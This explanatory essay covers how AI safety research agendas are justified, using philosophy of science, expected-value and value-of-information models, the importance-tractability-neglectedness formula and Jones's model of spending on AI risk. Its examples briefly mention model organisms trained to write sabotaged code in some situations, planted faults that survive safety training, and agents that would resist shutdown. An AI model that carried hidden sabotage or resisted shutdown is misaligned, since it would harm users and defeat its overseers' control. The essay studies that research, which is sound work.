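# How AI safety research agendas are justified by tractability and expected epistemic gain

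## What it means to justify research before the results are in

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or the pursuit of goals their developers never intended. Researchers tend to organise their work into agendas. An agenda is a stated set of connected problems, with a method for working on them and a reason to think that solving them would make AI safer.

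Some agendas are empirical. Researchers who build model organisms, for instance, deliberately train a model to have a known fault, such as writing sound code in one situation and sabotaged code in another, and then test which remedies remove it. Other agendas are theoretical. Work on the shutdown problem looks for a mathematical description of an agent that does its task well but has no incentive to prevent its operators from switching it off. A result there is a proof, or a counterexample showing that a proposed design fails.

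Research agendas need money and years of skilled people's time, and whoever supplies these must decide before there are many results. This is harder in AI safety than in most fields, because many agendas concern systems more capable than any that exist. We may not know whether a remedy that works on today's model organisms, or a theorem about an idealised agent, is useful until someone builds the kind of system it was meant for. So an agenda's backers have to argue from what the work might teach, how likely it is to do so, and how much money and time it would take. Philosophers of science call the property they are arguing for pursuitworthiness, meaning that an idea is worth working on, whether or not anyone should yet believe it.

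### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. Fischer (2025) reports in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* that, for Laudan, accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, for example when deciding whether a drug is safe enough to give to a volunteer. Pursuing a theory means working on it, and scientists often pursue theories that are plainly less worthy of belief than their rivals. Laudan was responding to a puzzle raised by Paul Feyerabend. If the standards for accepting a theory are demanding, a new theory will nearly always fail them because nobody has had time to test or develop it, so working on it looks irrational. Laudan replied that the decision to work on a theory should be judged by a different standard. Copernican astronomy, the atomic theory and quantum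 mechanics all had serious problems early on, but on Laudan's account the scientists who worked on them were still rational.

Laudan judged whether to accept a theory by the number and significance of the problems it has solved, compared with its competitors. He judged whether to pursue a research tradition by how fast it solves problems, so a tradition that has solved few can deserve more effort than an established one if it is now solving them faster.

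Laudan's rule of choosing theories by their rate of progress is attractive for a field with a track record but poor for a field without one. Fischer objects that it hardly helps in choosing between new theories, because Laudan did not explain how to measure the rate or how to weigh one solved problem against another. Barbara von Eckardt had already criticized the rule in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (1990), using cognitive science as the test case. The rule has similar problems in AI safety, where an agenda in its first year has no rate of progress, and founders who choose their own problems can achieve a high rate by choosing easy ones.

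A century before Laudan, the American philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce wrote that hypotheses arrive in "an overwhelming flood", and that testing any one of them uses time, energy and money that could have gone to other ideas. He concluded that scientists should choose which hypotheses to test on grounds of economy, and that no other serious consideration exists. Few of his successors go that far. But on his view, if a test takes few resources, that is a reason to run it, and he ranked a hypothesis that scientists can easily refute if it is false far above one with "the trifling merit of being likely".

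Peirce gives a practical rule for choosing among studies in a passage that an online text archive carries as *§23. Economy of Research* (2004). He argues that as knowledge becomes fuller and more precise, its value rises more and more slowly while its cost rises faster and faster. Every investigation therefore has a point past which it is not worth continuing, and some are not worth starting. Someone with several studies in view should begin with the one that gives the highest return and continue until a second would give an equal return, then run both at rates that keep their returns equal until a third becomes as good, and so on. In modern terms, Peirce's advice is to follow the marginal return, the gain from the next unit of money or labour, and ignore the average gain so far. A funder who took this advice would compare what one more researcher would add to interpretability (research that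 tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings) and to the shutdown problem, rather than ask which is the better agenda, and would expect the answer to change as either one gained researchers.

Peirce added two refinements that agenda proposals seldom mention. If one kind of knowledge can replace another, each deserves less work than it would on its own. If two kinds are useful only in combination, the weaker one deserves support even when it has almost no value by itself. A method for detecting a hidden fault in a model and a method for removing the fault seem to complement each other in this way.

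### The expected-value model

Nyrup (2014), in *How Explanatory Reasoning Justifies Pursuit*, turned Peirce's idea into a small piece of decision theory. Pursuing a hypothesis can end in three ways: the evidence is strong enough to accept it, strong enough to reject it, or too weak for either. Nyrup gave each ending a value and multiplied that value by its probability. For simplicity he left costs out and set the value of staying undecided at nil. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, restored the third ending and added the costs. Their model has three lines:

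$$EEV(p(H)) = EV(a(H)) \cdot Pr(a(H) \mid p(H)) + EV(r(H)) \cdot Pr(r(H) \mid p(H)) + EV(ag(H)) \cdot Pr(ag(H) \mid p(H))$$

$$EPC(p(H)) = PC(a(H)) \cdot Pr(a(H) \mid p(H)) + PC(r(H)) \cdot Pr(r(H) \mid p(H)) + PC(ag(H)) \cdot Pr(ag(H) \mid p(H))$$

$$P(H) = EEV(p(H)) - EPC(p(H))$$

The symbols mean the following.

- $H$ is the idea in question, and $p(H)$ is the decision to pursue it.
- $a(H)$, $r(H)$ and $ag(H)$ are the three endings: accepting $H$, rejecting it, and remaining agnostic, that is, undecided.
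- $EV$ is the epistemic value of an ending, how far it takes the researchers towards what they want to know.
- $PC$ is the practical cost of reaching an ending, in time, labour, money and equipment.
- $Pr(a(H) \mid p(H))$ is the probability of accepting $H$ given that someone pursues it, and likewise for the other two.
- $EEV$ is the expected epistemic value of pursuit (the same thing as expected epistemic gain), $EPC$ is the expected practical cost, and $P(H)$ is the pursuitworthiness of $H$.

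Two hypothetical agendas illustrate the arithmetic. Agenda A will probably succeed but has a modest payoff, while Agenda B is unlikely to succeed but has a much larger potential payoff. Each costs 3 units whether or not it succeeds.

| | Confirmed | Refuted | Undecided | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda A | 10 × 0.70 = 7 | 2 × 0.20 = 0.4 | 0 × 0.10 = 0 | 3 | 4.4 |
| Agenda B | 100 × 0.05 = 5 | 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 | 0 × 0.80 = 0 | 3 | 2.75 |
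| Agenda B, slightly likelier | 100 × 0.08 = 8 | 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 | 0 × 0.77 = 0 | 3 | 5.75 |

A ranks above B if the chance of confirming B is 5 percent, but below it if the chance is 8 percent. The ranking switches at about 6.7 percent. A's chance of success would have to drop from 70 percent to under 54 percent for A to fall to B's original level. The estimate for A can therefore be sixteen points too high without changing the ranking, while an error of less than two points in the estimate for B is enough to change it. I doubt that anyone can tell a 5 percent chance of solving a hard theoretical problem from an 8 percent chance, and for long shots the decision may depend on that difference.

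Curtis-Trudel and colleagues assign a separate cost to each outcome because an idea can be easy to confirm if true and hard to refute if false. Suppose that either agenda costs 3 units when it reaches an answer and 6 when it does not, since inconclusive projects tend to take longer. A's net value then falls from 4.4 to 4.1, while B's falls from 2.75 to 0.35 because B has an 80% chance of ending without an answer. By this calculation, an agenda with a clear stopping point is worth more than an otherwise identical one without it.

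Nyrup also gives a longer version of the formula that distinguishes between accepting a true hypothesis, accepting a false one, rejecting a false one and rejecting a true one. Accepting a false hypothesis matters a great deal in safety work, because a developer who wrongly believes that a remedy works may be worse off than one who knows that the question is open. If one in ten of A's confirmations is false and each false confirmation does 20 units of damage, the first term falls from 7 to 4.9 and A's net value falls to 2.3.

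The longer formula also implies that a more plausible hypothesis is not always a better one to work on. Nyrup gives the example of parity, the principle that nature treats a process and its mirror image alike. In 1956 T. D. Lee and C. N. Yang proposed that some particle decays violate parity, and they suggested experiments to check. Many of the physicists who took an interest expected the idea to fail, and Richard Feynman bet a colleague $50 to $1 that it would, and lost. The idea was worth testing because it would solve a standing puzzle if true and because there was a way to test it. Nyrup compares the case to treasure hunters who can search only one of two caves. If the treasure is equally likely to be in either, and one cave could hold twice as much, they should search that one, even though the larger prize doesn't make the treasure more likely to be there. Similarly, the good a research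 agenda would do if it worked is a fair reason to try it, but not evidence that it will work.

Nyrup expects the numbers to be rough estimates at best and does not claim that scientists would do better if they reasoned by formula. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues use the model to sort out the different reasons for pursuit, and they warn of "illusions of pursuitworthiness", cases where an idea looks more worth pursuing than it is. The units are also a problem, since the last line subtracts a cost from an amount of knowledge. Peirce solved this by defining the value of an investigation as the amount of money worth spending on it. That makes the subtraction legitimate, but someone still has to decide what that amount is.

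Particle physicists come closest to calculating the case for research in advance. Roser and colleagues (2023), whose report Fischer describes, compared 25 proposed colliders using a 30-parameter cost model and scores for technical risk. This was possible because physicists agree that a collider's energy and luminosity (roughly, how many collisions it produces) are reasonable proxies for what they might learn from it. AI safety has no such agreed proxy.

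An agenda is also broader than a hypothesis. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues wrote their model for single ideas and families of ideas, not whole research programmes, though they point out that anyone who takes up a programme also takes up some of its ideas. Fischer's work on experiments suggests that adding up the ideas one at a time would miss some of a programme's value. A laboratory or an instrument usually serves several questions, including some that nobody has thought of when the money is spent, and past success with similar equipment is a reason to expect more. A collection of model organisms built for one study can serve many later ones. A fair estimate for the agenda would count that reuse, which the formula misses when applied to the first study alone.

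### Experiments that teach something either way

Because the probability of success is the hardest number to estimate, there is a premium on experiments that do not depend on it much. Physicists call the argument for such an experiment a no-lose theorem. Fischer (2024), in *No-Lose Theorems and the Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, writes the expected epistemic gain of an experiment $E$ with two possible outcomes as

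$$EEG(E) = Pr(O_1) \cdot EG(O_1) + Pr(O_2) \cdot EG(O_2)$$

where $O_1$ is the outcome the experimenters mainly hope for, $O_2$ is the alternative, $Pr$ is the probability of each if the experiment goes ahead, and $EG$ is the epistemic gain it would bring. A no-lose situation arises when both gains are large and the two probabilities add up to nearly 1.

Suppose a study has a 95 percent chance of producing either the hoped-for outcome or an alternative, and each is worth 8 units of epistemic gain. An optimist who gives the hoped-for outcome a 90 percent chance and the alternative 5 percent calculates an expected gain of 7.6 units. A sceptic who reverses those probabilities gets the same figure. If the alternative is worth only 1 unit, the optimist's figure falls to 7.25 and the sceptic's to 1.3, so their disagreement about whether the idea is true now affects how much they expect to gain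 from the study.

The standard example of justifying research before the results are in is the search for the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had predicted to explain how certain other particles get their mass. In 1977 Lee, Quigg and Thacker showed that without it, the calculated probability of one kind of particle collision would grow with energy until it passed 1, which is impossible. So a collider that reached energies of around a trillion electronvolts would find either the Higgs boson or something new that did the same job. Physicists disagreed about which it would be, but the argument gave both camps a reason to build the collider. Physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012.

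Fischer sets three conditions for such an argument to hold. The experimenters must be able to run the experiment properly with reasonable effort, the theoretical assumptions behind the guarantee must be plausible, and every outcome must matter. Almost any failure teaches something, but a lesson like finding a loose cable in the detector would not justify funding the experiment. The search for supersymmetric particles, hypothetical partners to the known ones, met the second and third conditions less well. Its guarantee rested on a principle called naturalness, which physicists disputed and later adjusted several times, and when the particles did not appear, the result ruled out only some versions of the theory.

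Many safety experiments are proposed as if they would be informative whatever the result, like the Higgs search, but turn out more like the search for supersymmetry, where some results teach less than others. Suppose a team plants a fault in a model and then applies standard safety training. If the fault survives, the team has learnt that the training can fail. If the fault disappears, the training may be good, or the planted fault may have been easier to remove than one that arises by itself. The second result teaches less than the first, and a proposal that treats them as equally informative overstates its case. Fischer acknowledges that a no-lose argument also doesn't settle disagreements about what an outcome is worth. He declines to make such arguments a condition of funding, since that would penalise exploratory work that starts without a strong theory.

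### Learning something and lowering a risk

The discussion so far has concerned only knowledge. Fischer defines an epistemic gain as an achievement that improves what researchers know or their ability to find out more, and both Nyrup and Curtis-Trudel and colleagues set moral aims aside. But people fund AI safety research mostly to reduce risk, and arguments for agendas easily move from gains in knowledge to reductions in risk. Even if a project would teach us a great deal about how models deceive, for example, the claim that it would make deception less dangerous needs a separate argument.

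Part of the justification for research comes from what decision theorists call the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to turn out because somebody learned something before making it. Imagine a company deciding whether to release a model. A release is worth 10 if the model is sound and −40 if it has a hidden fault, holding it back is worth 0, and the company puts the chance of a fault at 10 percent. Releasing without a test has an expected value of 9 − 4 = 5, so the company releases. With a perfect test, it would release the sound model and hold back the faulty one, for an expected value of 9, so the test is worth 4.

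A test's value depends on the circumstances, even when what we learn from it is exactly the same. If the chance of a fault is one in a thousand, the value falls to 0.04. It falls to zero if competitors are so close behind that the company would release the model whatever the test showed, or if the result arrives a month after the release and nobody can withdraw the model. An experiment can be no-lose in Fischer's sense and still have no value in this sense, because neither answer would change what anybody does.

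An action can also lower risk considerably while teaching researchers almost nothing, as might happen if every developer adopted a known precaution. Basic theory is harder to assess because its effect on decisions depends on other research that nobody has done yet. Peirce allowed for this when he wrote that knowledge leading to other knowledge is more valuable in proportion to the trouble it saves. Supporters of a theoretical agenda can fairly cite this argument, but they should then say which later work the agenda would make easier and whose decisions that work would inform.

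Funders who compare whole problems usually work with three other terms. Importance is how much good would follow if the whole problem were solved. Tractability is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in resources, such as a doubling, would be expected to solve. Neglectedness is how few resources already go to the problem. A million dollars doubles the budget of a field that has $1 million but adds only one percent to that of a field that has $100 million. Importance measures good done rather than knowledge gained, so it belongs with the lowering of risk. Tractability plays part of the role that the probabilities play in Nyrup's formula. Neglectedness is a rough guide to how far a field has moved along Peirce's curve of rising costs and slowing returns, but a neglected problem can still be a poor use of money if it is neglected because nobody knows how to begin. With suitable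 units, multiplying the three gives an estimate of the good that one more dollar would do.

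## The case for explicit cost-effectiveness estimates

Funders often choose between research agendas without estimating anything, but their choices still imply estimates. Suppose a foundation backs any project whose expected benefit exceeds its cost, and it turns down a $10 million project that would be worth $1 billion if it succeeded. The foundation has acted as if the chance of success were below 1 percent. Owen Cotton-Barratt made this point in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It discusses problems such as fusion power and unproved mathematical conjectures, where nobody knows even to within a factor of ten how much work is needed. Governments and universities still decide how much to spend on these problems, so they are already judging when the work is worthwhile, and they may be judging badly.

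An explicit estimate lets other people criticise each input separately. In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt estimated the value of additional fusion research. He assumed that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that a working reactor would bring benefits of $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50 percent chance of success by the time total effort reaches 100 times its present level. These inputs give about $22 of benefit for each extra dollar. The figure falls to about $4 if the benefits are only $200 billion a year, and to about $11 if a 50 percent chance of success would take 10,000 times the present effort. Within these ranges, it is therefore more useful to argue about what cheap electricity would be worth than about how hard fusion is, and a reader could not work that out from the statement that fusion is promising but difficult.

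Explicit estimates can still rest on inaccurate inputs. Cotton-Barratt thought that his modelling assumptions would usually put the answer out by a factor of two or three, and the people who supply the inputs may have reasons to be optimistic. An error of that size hardly matters if the estimate is $22 of benefit per dollar, but it can reverse the decision if the estimate is $2. Rough calculations are therefore most useful for identifying options that are far above or below the funding threshold. For options near the threshold, funders still need their own judgement or that of a panel of experts who score each agenda.

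### The three-factor formula

The usual way to organise such an estimate is to multiply importance, tractability and neglectedness. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, devised the framework, and the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours developed it further. Early versions scored tractability by impression. 80,000 Hours then gave it its present numerical definition, as *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains, and with that change the three factors multiply into a quantity with a meaning. In the version in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, they are:

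$$\underbrace{\frac{\text{good done}}{\%\text{ of problem solved}}}_{\text{importance}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\%\text{ of problem solved}}{\%\text{ increase in resources}}}_{\text{tractability}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\%\text{ increase in resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}}_{\text{neglectedness}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

The "% of problem solved" at the bottom of the first fraction cancels with the top of the second, and the "% increase in resources" at the bottom of the second cancels with the top of the third, leaving the good done by one more dollar.

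Suppose solving a problem would be worth $10 billion, so each percent of it is worth $100 million. The field has $50 million in funding, so a 1 percent increase costs $500,000. If that increase solves 0.07 percent of the problem, it produces $7 million of benefit, or $14 for each dollar.

The same formula in calculus shows where one of the main objections comes from. Let $V$ be the value of solving the whole problem, $R$ the resources it already receives, and $p(R)$ the share of the problem that those resources solve. Then

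$$\text{gain per extra dollar} = V \cdot p'(R) = V \times \big(R \cdot p'(R)\big) \times \frac{1}{R}$$

The middle term is tractability and the last is neglectedness. The $R$ in tractability cancels with the $R$ in neglectedness, so a critic can fairly ask why anyone should separate the two. To estimate what share of a problem a 10 percent larger budget would solve, you need some idea of what the extra money would buy. Once you have that, you can multiply it by importance without calculating the other two terms.

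A funder who can estimate a project's effect directly does not need to assess importance, tractability and neglectedness separately. For a broad field, assessing the three factors can help. Few people have any sense of how much of the alignment problem $1,000 would solve, but they may have a view about what would happen if the field had twice as many researchers, and they can look up the field's size. 80,000 Hours counts fewer than 10,000 people worldwide working on reducing the risks from AI. The three factors are more useful still if tractability varies much less between problems than importance and neglectedness do, because a bad guess about tractability then causes only a limited error.

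The formula's result also depends on how broadly the problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, so malaria looks more pressing than global health even though it is part of global health. That is reasonable if malaria is an unusually good problem to work on, but a motivated person can use the same effect to raise a score. For example, a researcher could count only the five people who use their method for finding hidden goals in language models, which makes the problem look extremely neglected, and then claim the importance of alignment as a whole. To prevent this, importance and neglectedness have to be estimated for the same problem.

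Neglectedness is the easiest factor to measure, but it can mislead. 80,000 Hours puts spending on global health at about $300 billion a year and spending against factory farming at under $100 million, a gap large enough to matter. But dividing by resources makes sense only if returns diminish because people take the best opportunities first. Some work has increasing returns. A programme to vaccinate billions of people, for example, achieves almost nothing with either $1 million or $2 million. 80,000 Hours thinks that increasing returns are rare across whole problem areas and more likely within a single organisation, where a team of two may not be able to do a quarter of what a team of eight can.

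80,000 Hours gives ageing as an example of a problem that is neglected partly because many scientists think it is very hard. Ageing accounts for almost two-thirds of ill health, but few institutes work on its causes. Counting only dedicated staff can still understate the effort on a problem, since most progress on ageing probably comes from biomedical research with other aims. The same is true of AI safety, because companies want models that follow instructions and so pay for a good deal of work that bears on alignment without calling it safety research. An agenda's own budget therefore understates the effort on it if it is close to that work, but may be an accurate guide if no company needs the agenda.

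Finally, the formula assumes that extra effort makes the problem smaller, which critics of alignment research dispute for some agendas. If extra effort made the problem worse, tractability would be negative, and the argument for working on neglected problems would become an argument against it.

### A problem of unknown difficulty

The formula doesn't provide a value for tractability. Cotton-Barratt's model provides one for problems that people need to solve only once and that are unlike any they have solved before, such as proving a conjecture. Proofreading a book doesn't qualify, because we know roughly how long a page takes.

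The model assumes that each problem has a difficulty $D$, the minimum effort needed to solve it, and that any less effort achieves nothing. If $D$ were known, a graph of success against effort would be a single step. Because nobody knows $D$ beforehand, the graph of expected success is a smooth curve whose shape depends on what people believe about $D$.

Cotton-Barratt then makes the ignorance precise. Someone doesn't know the order of magnitude of $D$ if there is no amount $X$ for which they put more than about a 30 percent chance on $D$ lying between $X$ and $10X$. A simple belief with roughly this character is log-uniform, which means that it gives equal probability to each tenfold range of effort: $D$ is as likely to be between $100 million and $1 billion as between $1 billion and $10 billion. Such a belief needs a lower end $x$, where success first becomes plausible, and an upper end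 $y$. Cotton-Barratt calls it a box, because the graph is flat between those two points. The chance that effort $z$ is enough is the share of the box, measured in logarithms, that lies below $z$:

$$Pr(D \le z) = \frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

On a logarithmic scale, every doubling of effort covers the same distance, so each doubling within the range the box covers adds the same chance of success. This pattern is called logarithmic returns.

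If a field has spent $z$ without success, and would have recognised success, then $D$ must be larger than $z$. Removing the part of the box below $z$ and rescaling the rest gives the chance that a further amount $\Delta$ solves the problem:

$$Pr(D \le z+\Delta \mid D > z) = \frac{\ln\big((z+\Delta)/z\big)}{\ln(y/z)}$$

Suppose a field has spent $100 million without solving its problem, and a funder is considering adding $10 million. The funder thinks the total spending needed for a solution is log-uniformly distributed between $100 million and $100 billion. The grant would raise total spending by a factor of 1.1, and the range spans a factor of 1,000, so the chance of success is $\ln(1.1)/\ln(1000) = 0.095/6.91$, or about 1.4 percent. That is roughly $725 million per expected solution. The grant looks good if a solution would be worth much more than that and would not have come without the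 money.

The following table shows how far the answer moves when one assumption changes.

| Assumption changed | Chance that $10 million solves the problem |
|---|---|
| None: difficulty from $100 million to $100 billion | 1.4% |
| Upper bound of $100 trillion | 0.7% |
| Even chance that the problem is insoluble | 0.7% |
| $1 billion already spent, not $100 million | 0.2% |
| Belief spread evenly over dollars, not their logarithm | 0.01% |

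Raising the upper bound a thousandfold only halves the chance, because the range of possible difficulties then spans six factors of ten instead of three. This has the same effect as learning that there is a 50% chance that no amount of effort would work. A reader of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* asked how long he should practise a magic spell, and Cotton-Barratt agreed in reply that the model assumes a solution exists. If the probability that one exists is $p$, he said, the work is worth $p$ times as much as it would be if a solution were certain to exist.

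This $p$ must be today's estimate, which accounts for the failures so far. Suppose the funder initially thought the problem equally likely to be soluble or insoluble and, if it was soluble, spread the probability evenly over five tenfold ranges of cost, from $1 million to $100 billion. Once the field has spent $100 million without success, the first two ranges are ruled out. The chance that the problem is soluble falls from 50 to 37.5 percent, and the chance that the next $10 million solves it is about 0.5 percent.

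The last row of the table matters most. If the funder had spread the same belief evenly over dollars, a difficulty of $50 to $60 billion would be as likely as one of $10 to $20 billion, most of the probability would be at much higher costs, and the next $10 million would have about a one in 10,000 chance of success. The model's high chance of success for small sums therefore comes from the log-uniform belief. That belief is a reasonable way to represent ignorance, but people who know something about a field can do better. Even for fusion, nobody expects an extra $100 to produce a reactor the same day. Cotton-Barratt gives the case of a task with a predictable part that costs 1,000 units however cleverly the rest is done, so spending less than 1,000 has no chance of success. In the reverse case, people know a slow method that costs 100,000 and are looking for a faster one, so there is a spike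 of probability at 100,000.

Someone who claims to know nothing at all could instead use a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail and no upper bound. The next dollar's chance of success is then $\alpha/z$, where $\alpha$ describes how thick the tail is, compared with $1/(z \ln(y/z))$ under the box. Both fall roughly in inverse proportion to $z$, the amount the field has already spent, so the case for neglected problems doesn't depend on which one is used. Cotton-Barratt prefers the box because people find it easier to guess an upper bound than the thickness of a tail.

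The chance of success still has to become a value. Someone would often solve a soluble research problem eventually, so the counterfactual impact of a grant is mostly that the solution comes sooner. Cotton-Barratt models this by supposing that other funders' budgets grow steadily and don't react to the grant. If the solution would have come in year $n$, when the field spends $R(n)$ a year, one extra dollar brings it forward by $1/R(n)$ of a year. With some further simplification, the value of a dollar is approximately

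$$\frac{B \cdot p}{R_0 \cdot \ln(y/z)}$$

where $B$ is the yearly benefit of having the solution, $R_0$ is the field's present yearly spending, and $p$ is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches $y$. This is the formula that gave $22 for fusion. It also has the shape of the three-factor formula, with $B$ as importance, $1/R_0$ as neglectedness and $p/\ln(y/z)$ as tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce it, and he took the match as some evidence that the informal version was sound.

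Yearly benefit is an awkward measure for AI safety, because a method for aligning a dangerous system may be worth little if it arrives after the system. The estimate should instead use the chance of finding a solution before some deadline. Suppose other funders will raise the total for the earlier $100 million field to $1 billion by the deadline. The model gives them a one in three chance of succeeding without help. An extra $10 million then raises the final total to $1.01 billion and adds $\ln(1.01)/\ln(1000)$, or 0.14 percent, to the chance of success. That is a tenth of the 1.4 percent calculated from today's total alone. A funder who expects a field to grow quickly should therefore give much less weight to how small it is now, unless early work makes later work more productive or attracts the later funding.

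### Logarithmic returns across a whole field

So far the logarithm has described a belief about one problem. Cotton-Barratt argues that actual results in a field with many separate problems should follow the same curve. He assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude and that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable. Each tenfold range of difficulty then contains about as many problems as the one below it and yields roughly the same total benefit, but takes about ten times as much work. Returns therefore follow the logarithm if researchers do the easiest problems first. When he modelled researchers who know nothing about the problems and work on all of them in parallel, the curve kept its general shape, though returns fell somewhat more slowly than the logarithm predicts.

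Some historical evidence suggests that research has logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources for science grow exponentially. Approvals of new drugs in the US have also risen roughly linearly despite exponentially growing budgets, although other explanations exist. If the pattern holds, a funder can estimate the value of extra money from past progress. For example, if medical research grows by 3 percent a year and healthy life expectancy by six months a decade, each 3 percent increase in total effort has added about 0.6 months of healthy life.

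AI safety may be too young for logarithmic returns to apply. Cotton-Barratt expects the logarithmic pattern to fail at the beginning and end of a field. He cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that used the number of leading contributors as a proxy for progress and found logarithmic behaviour in mature fields and square-root behaviour in new ones. When a field's resources quadruple, the value of the next dollar falls to a quarter under logarithmic returns, but only to a half under square-root returns. If young fields follow a square root, the three-factor formula with constant tractability discounts a growing safety agenda too heavily.

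The assumption about benefits could also fail. In a field where one discovery would be worth more than everything else together, progress comes in a jump, and Cotton-Barratt recommends returning to the single-problem model. One of the main disputes between safety researchers is whether alignment is a field of many useful results or a single hard problem with some easier ones around it. The answer affects how much they should value small, steady gains.

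### Can tractability vary by more than 100 times?

People who use the three-factor formula often claim that most problems worth considering differ in tractability by no more than a factor of about 100. If they're right, and two problems are equally neglected but one is 10,000 times more important, the more important one is the better choice no matter how hard it looks.

The argument assumes that each doubling of resources is equally valuable. In the worked example above, the next doubling has a 10 percent chance of solving the problem ($\ln 2/\ln 1000$), which serves as the baseline. If a problem were ten times less tractable, the next doubling would have a 1 percent chance of solving it, and even ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase in resources, would have only about a 10 percent chance. That is a strong claim about any problem that people have barely begun to work on. If a problem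 were ten times more tractable than the baseline, the next doubling would be certain to solve it, and important problems that easy don't usually stay unsolved for long. So for most candidate problems, the next doubling has between a 1 and 100 percent chance of success.

Cotton-Barratt reaches a similar conclusion by splitting tractability into three parts: the chance $p$ that the problem ever gets solved, the factor $1/\ln(y/z)$, and a correction for whether present effort is anywhere near the range in which success is plausible. Because of the logarithm, even large disagreements about the effort required change the estimate little. If one person thinks a solution needs up to 100 times the effort so far and another thinks it needs up to a million times, their estimates differ by a factor of three. But either of the other two parts can bring tractability close to zero. The first does so for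 a perpetual motion machine, and the third for sending people to other stars in the next few years. 80,000 Hours' scoring table for tractability allows for such cases, running from 100 percent per doubling down to 0.01 percent, a 10,000-fold range.

The claim therefore holds only if the problem is solvable, somebody has a plausible way to start, and returns are roughly logarithmic at the present scale. Alignment as a whole does not clearly meet any of these conditions. Nobody has shown whether people can reliably control the goals of a system much more capable than themselves. Some researchers have methods they can test on current models, but others think those methods do not address the central difficulty and that nobody has a good plan for it. The model also assumes that researchers would recognise success, so that spending without success teaches them something about the difficulty. But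 an alignment method might seem to work on every existing system and fail on a later one, so researchers might not know whether they had passed the threshold.

Tractability is easier to estimate for narrower agendas. Finding a way to detect one kind of planted fault in a model organism, for example, is almost certainly possible, and researchers know how to begin and will know when they have succeeded. For such problems, a tractability within ten times of the baseline in either direction is a fair guess. But that hundredfold range was meant for comparing causes whose budgets differ by a factor of a thousand or more, and it is too wide to help much in comparing safety agendas. Two agendas may differ by only five or ten times in how many people work on them, and their backers often claim the same importance, so a hundredfold uncertainty about tractability is larger than everything else in the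 formula.

### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Jones (2025), an economist, applies the same kind of reasoning to AI risk as a whole in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, which asks what share of its income a country should spend on lowering the chance that AI causes human extinction. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, a person would pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. Jones points out that the US gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it faced a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent.

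In his model a typical person divides income between consumption and risk reduction for a period of years, at the end of which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The best level of spending satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \cdot \delta \cdot \tilde{V}$$

where $s$ is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, $\delta$ is the probability of extinction, and $\tilde{V}$ is the value of the person's remaining life, about 180 times a year's consumption. The remaining term, $\eta$, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. This is the three-factor formula in another form. The risk times the value of life is importance, $\eta$ is tractability, and $1/s$ is neglectedness, so the equation finds the level of spending at which the last dollar brings exactly one dollar of benefit. With deliberately low guesses, Jones gets 0.01 × 1% × 180, or about 1.8 percent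 of GDP.

For the full calculation, he assumes that some of the risk will remain however much is spent, and that spending removes the rest at a steadily falling rate. The effectiveness parameter, $\xi$, is the share of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on the problem.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
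| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Effectiveness, $\xi$ | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Value placed on future generations | None | None |

The best level of spending in the baseline case is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Halving the initial risk lowers it to 8.3 percent, while counting future people equal in number to the present population raises it to 29.5 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best level averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. Spending at least 1 percent was worthwhile in 65.1 percent of the runs, and the best amount was zero in 33.1 percent. Raising the maximum risk from 2 to 10 percent increased the share of runs in which spending at least 1 percent was worthwhile to 86.5 percent. One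 percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. Jones told him that whatever the right number is, it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

The result depends heavily on $\xi$, so the next table varies it and keeps every other input at its baseline. Jones reports the rows for 80, 50, 20 and 10 percent, and the 16 percent row comes from solving his equation.

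| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 15.8% |
| 20% | 7.2% |
| 16% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 0 |

The recommendation changes from nothing to several percent of GDP as $\xi$ moves from 15 to 20 percent. Jones cites no evidence for any particular value, and such evidence is hard to imagine, since nobody has spent anything like a year's GDP on reducing one risk. The simulations don't solve this problem, because they give equal weight to every value between 0 and 99 percent, so only about 15 percent of the draws fall below the baseline threshold for worthwhile spending. Someone who doubts that money can buy much safety would put far more weight on values below that threshold, and would get far more runs that recommend no spending. The 65 percent figure therefore reflects the chosen ranges and shouldn't be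 read as the probability that large spending is right.

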